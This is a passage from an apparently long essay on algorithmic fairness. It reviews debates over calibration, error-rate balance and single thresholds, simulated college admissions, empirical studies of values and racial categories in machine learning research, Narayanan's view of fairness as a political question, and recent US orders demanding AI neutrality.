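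Finally, they argued that calibration is useful but far too weak. Suppose a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who live mostly in neighbourhoods with high default rates, and that Black and white applicants within each neighbourhood default equally often. If the bank scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history, its scores are calibrated, yet it turns away Black applicants who would have qualified on their own records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Similarly, in the table above, a designer could give everyone in group 2 the group's average risk of 28 percent. The scores would be calibrated, and the court would release everyone in group 2 while still detaining half of group 1.

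These arguments are strong against anyone who treats equal error rates or calibration as proof of fair treatment. They are less conclusive against someone who thinks society should spread the burden of wrongful detention evenly across groups, even if that makes people somewhat less safe. That person disagrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel about values, and the arithmetic in the table cannot resolve that disagreement.

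### What a single threshold presupposes

The rule also requires value judgments. Someone has to set the ratio *c*/*b*, which no data set contains, by deciding how many detentions are worth preventing one crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this. They recommend separating the statistical problem of estimating risk from the policy problem of deciding what to do about it, and say that algorithms "cannot dictate policy". In their view, a designer who alters risk scores to satisfy a fairness criterion mixes the two problems.

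Using the same threshold for everyone also presupposes that mistakes do the same harm whoever they affect. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that policymakers might set a higher threshold for single parents, because detaining them does more social harm. Citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, they allow that detaining Black defendants might, hypothetically, harm society more than detaining white defendants, which could justify different thresholds by race. Whether to treat equal risks equally therefore depends on a moral and empirical judgment about harm.

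Corbett-Davies and Goel say that single thresholds are also of limited value when a decision about one person affects others, which economists call an externality. For example, a diverse student body may benefit everyone at a university, and lenders might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by using different standards for different groups. The same is true if predictions reinforce themselves, as when police patrol the areas where they recorded crime before and so record more of it there. But Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that these cases justify the popular criteria, which they say can make the problems worse.

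They consider label bias, meaning errors in the recorded outcome, perhaps the most serious obstacle. In the earlier hypothetical, police catch 85 percent of Black reoffenders and 65 percent of white ones. If these shares hold at every level of risk, a court that set its threshold at a 50 percent risk of arrest would in effect be using a threshold of 59 percent risk of reoffending for Black defendants and 77 percent for white defendants.

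Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violence, citing evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes matches victims' reports. That would reduce the measurement problem, but choosing which outcome to predict also means deciding which harms justify detention.

The rule also takes the available options for granted. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) criticizes technical work on fairness in general for often accepting the purpose of a model, the people subject to it and the choices open to the decision-maker, although each affects whether the model makes society fairer. A court that can only detain or release might reasonably use a threshold, but a county that could pay for treatment or other support faces a different problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly anticipate this objection, writing that detention is not the only alternative to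 release and citing work on rehabilitation. However, leaving the options to policymakers doesn't make the resulting threshold neutral.

### Pareto dominance in college admissions

The 2018 argument works best when people agree on costs and benefits. In a much longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people disagree. A defender of fairness criteria could say that the criteria are useful in those cases because they settle disputes between competing goals.

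Their main example is a college that has room for only some of its applicants. Everyone on the admissions committee wants a class that is better prepared academically and has more students from a disadvantaged group, but the members disagree about how much of one goal to give up for the other. A policy is Pareto dominated if another available policy does better on both goals. The policies that are not dominated form the Pareto frontier. Members can reasonably disagree about which of these policies to choose, but none has a reason to want a dominated one.

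Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a college with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They tested five fairness criteria that refer to cause and effect. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, is a version of error rate balance. It requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. Every policy that met any of the five criteria was Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by dropping the criterion.

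They then proved that this holds for three kinds of criteria, including counterfactual equalized odds, in all but a negligible set of possible populations. The proof starts from the fact that every policy on the frontier uses a cutoff for each group. With two groups, the number of available places determines one cutoff once the other is chosen, and requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate then fixes both. Admission rates among applicants who would not graduate can therefore be equal only by coincidence.

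A similar result covers ordinary error rate balance, but not demographic parity or equal false positive rates alone, because each of these adds only one condition, which the two cutoffs can sometimes satisfy. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss, which could be small in a particular case.

The most extreme result concerns counterfactual fairness. Under this criterion, an applicant's chance of admission must be the same, on average, as it would have been if the applicant had belonged to another race, counting every way in which race might have changed the applicant's schooling and test score. In the admissions example, only a lottery satisfies it. The reasoning goes as follows:

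1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, and call that chance *h*.
2. In the other group, this applicant might have had any test score. The criterion therefore requires some average of the chances in the other group to equal *h*.
3. Nobody's chance is above *h*, so the average can equal *h* only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance.
4. Everyone in the applicant's own group must also match an average of chances in the other group, so their chance is *h* too.

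The college must then admit all applicants with equal probability, regardless of their preparation. The same happens in this example under path-specific fairness, a variant that counts only some routes of influence, such as from race through schooling to test scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could satisfy the criterion by admitting people based on age alone. The result does not hold if race shifts every test score by the same number of points, because the college could then lower one group's cutoff by that amount. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think such a uniform effect is unlikely and regard the lottery as an unintended consequence of the mathematics.

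### From risk estimates to policy choices

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel mostly recommended accurate estimates and equal treatment of equal risks, and left policy to others. The 2023 version is openly consequentialist, meaning it judges decision rules by their results. It urges readers to recognise "algorithms as encoding policy choices" and to design them accordingly.

The change also softened one of their earlier conclusions. In 2018 they described a sex-blind score as a form of discrimination against women. By 2023 they were weighing the harms of ignoring protected attributes against the benefits. In one of their medical examples, a diabetes model that ignores race underestimates the risk for Asian patients, so screening everyone at a nominal risk of 1.5 percent means screening Asian patients at an actual risk of about 3 percent and white patients at 1 percent. But a model that uses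 race might encourage false beliefs about inherent racial differences, and they accept that ignoring race is sometimes the better choice.

The dominance theorem is a deduction that people of any politics can accept. Whether colleges should therefore abandon the criteria depends on which goals count. If a committee member values equal treatment for its own sake, a policy that provides it does better on one of that member's goals and is no longer dominated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that someone might favour fair procedures on principle, or because they build trust. They reply that supporters of the mathematical definitions have often not explained the ethics behind them, and that without that explanation it is better to look at consequences. The challenge is reasonable, but it makes consequentialism the default, and a believer in fair procedures could just as well ask consequentialists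 to justify their view first.

In the theorem, a policy also counts as available if it fits the number of places, whether or not it is legal. Policies on the frontier generally use different cutoffs for different racial groups. As the authors note, the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions in 2023. American colleges may therefore be unable to adopt the policies that beat those satisfying the fairness criteria.

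The two camps moved closer together on who should choose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest adapting the "democratic mechanisms" that produce legislation, and point to surveys that asked a diverse sample of Americans how to balance competing goals in government benefit programmes. Wong would probably find surveys inadequate, like the crowdsourced vote, because respondents don't have to give each other reasons.

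A democratically chosen policy can also have bad consequences. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill to require equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk tools. It never passed, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite it as an example of the influence of criteria they think harmful. A legislature that adopted such a rule after hearing their objections could satisfy Wong's conditions, even though the researchers would expect the rule to hurt the people it was meant to protect.

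## Studies of the field's own values from 2021 to 2026

The arguments so far are mostly about which fairness criteria people should use and who should choose them. Other researchers studied empirically what research papers present as good and what they leave out.

### What highly cited papers value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. These are general machine learning papers, not fairness research. The team read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property that the authors treated as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and had a list of 59 after annotating over 3,500 sentences.

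| What the authors do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Praise performance, such as accuracy | 96% |
| Praise generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Praise efficiency | 84% |
| Praise novelty | 77% |
| Mention no societal need | 68% |
| Rigorously link their work to a societal need | 4% |
| Mention no possible harm | 98% |
| Mention justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

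Pairs of annotators checked 40 percent of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time about which values were present. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.45. The two figures probably differ because annotators leave most values unmarked, and so often agree by default. Kappa was higher for societal needs (0.60) and possible harms (0.79). The annotators also largely agreed on which values were most common, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

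Birhane and colleagues use "value" broadly, for any property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. Several of their most common values, such as generalization and quantitative evidence, look epistemic. A paper that praises accuracy expresses a value in this sense, but it could still be value-neutral. The counts alone therefore don't show that machine learning is political.

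### From the counts to "centralization of power"

Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that help people who are already powerful and neglect the least advantaged. They base this mainly on how the papers they studied treat those two values, and on who wrote and funded the papers.

Authors usually measure performance as average accuracy, with every case counting equally. Suppose a small group supplies 5 percent of the test cases, and a model gets 70 percent of that group's cases right and 95 percent of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is almost 94 percent, which hides the poor result for the small group. An engineer trying to raise the overall score also gains 19 times as much from a one-point improvement on the majority as from the same improvement on the small group. Equal weighting is a choice that favors larger groups,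 and none of the 100 papers discusses it. This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it resembles Johnson's point about simplicity in the Ambien trials.

The argument about efficiency is weaker. Only 15 percent of the papers that praise efficiency value low resource use. Many others present efficiency as a way to build larger systems, which Birhane and colleagues think favours organisations with the most computing power. But one of their randomly chosen quotations describes an image model with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that runs 6.1 times faster than its rival. A small laboratory could also benefit from such a model. Who gains more depends on who can get data and computers, and at what price, and the wording of papers doesn't show that.

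The papers' links to companies did grow considerably:

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a Big Tech company | 13% | 47% |
| Any tie to a company, including funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a Big Tech company, including funding | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues describe this growth as consistent with values that centralize power. They don't compare the values in papers with and without company ties, which would be a more direct test. They also don't compare machine learning with other technical fields, whose authors may mention social needs just as rarely. A rough automated check in their appendix suggests that talk of performance has gradually become more common at NeurIPS since 1987, though they warn readers not to rely on it.

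The papers behind the finding about harms all came out before 2020. Practice has changed since then, with NeurIPS asking authors for a statement of broader impacts from that year.

Birhane and colleagues anticipated some objections to their method. They chose influential papers on purpose, because such papers show what the community rewards, and they aimed for depth instead of a representative sample. They accept that other readers might label some sentences differently, but expect them to find the same dominant values. Because they looked specifically for ethical values, they are confident that these were rare. They also described their own backgrounds, which include community organizing, so that readers could look for biases the team had missed. These points defend the counts well but do less to support the claim about power, since every annotator was also an author, and their agreement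 is a poor guide to how a sceptic would read the same sentences.

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They defined ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and used word lists to detect the values in the rest. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed values and false alarms lower the score.

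In AI-related fields such as computer vision, authors stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as in the smaller study. Authors in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, which suggests that the emphasis on efficiency may be partly a habit of computer science rather than specific to AI or its corporate funders. In human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing, authors were less likely to mention efficiency or novelty and more likely to mention openness, so the priorities of machine learning are not inevitable. But Jiang and colleagues covered only abstracts, where authors have little room to discuss harms, and did not test the claim about power.

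### How fairness researchers classify race

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs examined 60 papers that discuss both fairness and race, from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the field's leading conference. Fairness criteria compare groups, so researchers have to define the groups before they can test whether a criterion is met.

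Twenty-four of the papers used specific racial categories, with 14 schemes among them. The most common, in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. No paper used the exact categories of the US census. Only three explained what they did with multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out.

Such choices can change a result. Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 40 of 100 Black defendants who do not reoffend, 25 of 100 white defendants who do not, and 2 of 20 such defendants who are both Black and white. The gap in false positive rates depends on how the researcher counts the last group:

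| Treatment of multiracial defendants | Black rate | White rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Count them as Black | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| Count them as white | 40% | 22.5% | 17.5 |

An auditor who tolerates a gap of 10 points could pass or fail the same algorithm, depending on how people are sorted into groups. Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could hide discrimination by choosing categories that make the groups look equal.

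Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their categories, and some of those reasons were practical. One team considered only the percentages of Black and white residents in each community, to keep the computation manageable. Another had no data on protected attributes, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the data set instead.

Abdu and colleagues call the choice of racial categories value-laden and political. Whatever the motive, the choice affects who appears to suffer discrimination, so it needs a justification that mathematics cannot supply. The missing explanations do not show a political motive, since many authors may simply have used whatever data they had. Abdu and colleagues make no claims beyond their sample, in which Abdu alone labelled the papers, and they note that the conference has since become more self-critical. In 2024, Mickel wrote in *Racial/Ethnic Categories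 in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers still paid little attention to justifying their categories, and proposed a standard form for documenting them.

The 60 papers also appeal to different values from general machine learning papers. Half appeal to performance and 45 percent to justice, which none of the 100 papers in the earlier study mentioned. This is unsurprising in papers chosen for being about fairness, but it means that many fairness researchers state moral aims openly. It is only weak evidence of which political side they favour, because Abdu and colleagues counted equity, equality and merit all as justice, and people on the left and right weigh these very differently.

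### Fairness as a "back door for values"

Narayanan celebrated the variety of fairness definitions in his 2018 tutorial but now thinks the definitions matter very little. He describes co-writing a textbook on the subject as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he argues that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, including the officials who use a score and the people they judge. He considers it a category error to look for fairness in the algorithm alone.

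After Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson traced this gap to judges in mostly white rural counties, who became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An audit of the score alone would have missed the cause. Narayanan adds that even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing anyone for crimes they have not yet committed.

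He also offers a political explanation for the field's interest in fairness. He describes the US movement as a coalition of civil rights and consumer groups, academics, journalists, progressive lawmakers, auditors, and diversity consultants who believe technology should serve justice and not just profit. Fairness gave computer scientists clean mathematical problems, lawyers new questions under existing discrimination law, and journalists stories that readers grasped immediately. Companies found it less threatening than calls for deeper reform.

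Narayanan also writes that fairness provided "a back door for values". Americans argue about redistribution with little prospect of agreement, but presenting the same questions as technical problems, or as the enforcement of existing law, seemed to let experts make progress without a political fight. He calls this a mirage, because someone still has to decide how strongly to correct a disparity. He cites a 2017 warning from his co-author Solon Barocas that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people recognised this.

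Narayanan uses Amazon's free same-day delivery to illustrate the problem. In 2016 journalists found that the share of white residents whose neighbourhoods qualified was over double the share of Black residents. Amazon said that it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates inequalities that segregation and income differences created. But he sees no technical answer to how large a disparity is acceptable, or how far one company must make up for centuries of injustice. Researchers could devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He concludes that these questions belong in democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections, and that scholars should try to change public opinion instead of the decisions themselves.

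He grants that some cases need no such debate. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police altered a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. In his view, companies and governments have generally been willing to fix such problems, though only after public scrutiny or legal pressure. He credits the fairness movement with supplying that pressure, but thinks such cases are few.

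This is the clearest statement by a leading fairness researcher that the choice should be made through public politics. But part of the argument is strategic. Narayanan points out that redistribution is unpopular in the United States and predicts fierce resistance to any criterion the public dislikes. That is a reason to persuade people first, but it does not establish their right to decide. Wong's appeal to the people affected by a decision better supports that right.

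Narayanan's chapter offers a former insider's informed testimony as evidence about the field's politics. He admits that he is generalizing broadly, and he does not count how many researchers hold which views. He describes a whole advocacy movement, which includes progressive lawmakers and diversity consultants and plausibly leans left, but the academics in it may differ from the rest.

His alternative still allows for quantitative research. He praises a survey in which Stevenson and the legal scholar Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a certain crime and spending a given time in jail. They concluded that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Under the threshold rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel defended, that much harm would set the threshold so high that hardly anyone's estimated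 risk would exceed it.

Narayanan also doubts that officials can state such costs in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people discover how they weigh their values only by choosing between particular policies. If so, it is a mistake to ask a legislature for a ratio of costs to benefits and then build an algorithm around it, because officials may need to see a threshold's effects before they know whether they accept it.

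Narayanan's chapter appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of paired essays edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. It is paired with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, who argues that fairness has no single ideal definition and exists only in particular contexts, so the two agree on a good deal. In a blog response, shirandudy takes Narayanan to be mainly criticizing audits that check a system's outputs against technical definitions without regard to context.

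Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, also argue that the pursuit of algorithmic fairness keeps failing. They would instead pursue "algorithmic reparation", which aims at repair and redress. This makes the redistributive aim explicit. If Narayanan is right about American opinion, supporters of reparation would still have to win over the public.

### The US government's demand for neutrality

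By 2026 some fairness researchers started from the premise that algorithmic fairness is not value-neutral. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that "the era of assumed neutrality has irrevocably ended", and Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, call fairness a human judgment shaped by people's values and experiences. Technical work still continues, and much of Ferrara's thesis develops statistical tests, for example to tell whether a disparity in a small group is more than chance.

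In January 2025 US President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July he signed a second order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", and naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. The July order covers language models, so it does not set which error rates a court's risk score should equalise.

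The philosopher Ricky Mouser criticised the January order in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA. Mouser points out that the same passage goes on to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", which are values too. The previous administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had called for protection against algorithmic discrimination. According to Mouser, the government has since effectively banned at least nine of the words that the blueprint used to explain this, including "race", "sex" and "equitable".

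Mouser also criticises fairness researchers, arguing that each fairness metric contains its own philosophy of fairness, but most researchers look up a few popular papers, copy their metrics and try to beat their results. Some metrics therefore became standard for what Mouser calls "(essentially) socially random reasons", and their adoption settled moral trade-offs before any ethicist or regulator was involved. Mouser offers no data on how often this happens. If it is common, the field's usual metrics contain value judgments that nobody made deliberately, which is different from an organised political agenda.

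The government's demand can be met if it only forbids changing accurate answers to suit a cause, which in Phillips-Brown's terms means stopping outside values from overriding a system's aim. An order against all value judgments would be impossible to follow, because leaving a score unadjusted is also a choice, as Darlington's algebra showed when *k* was zero.
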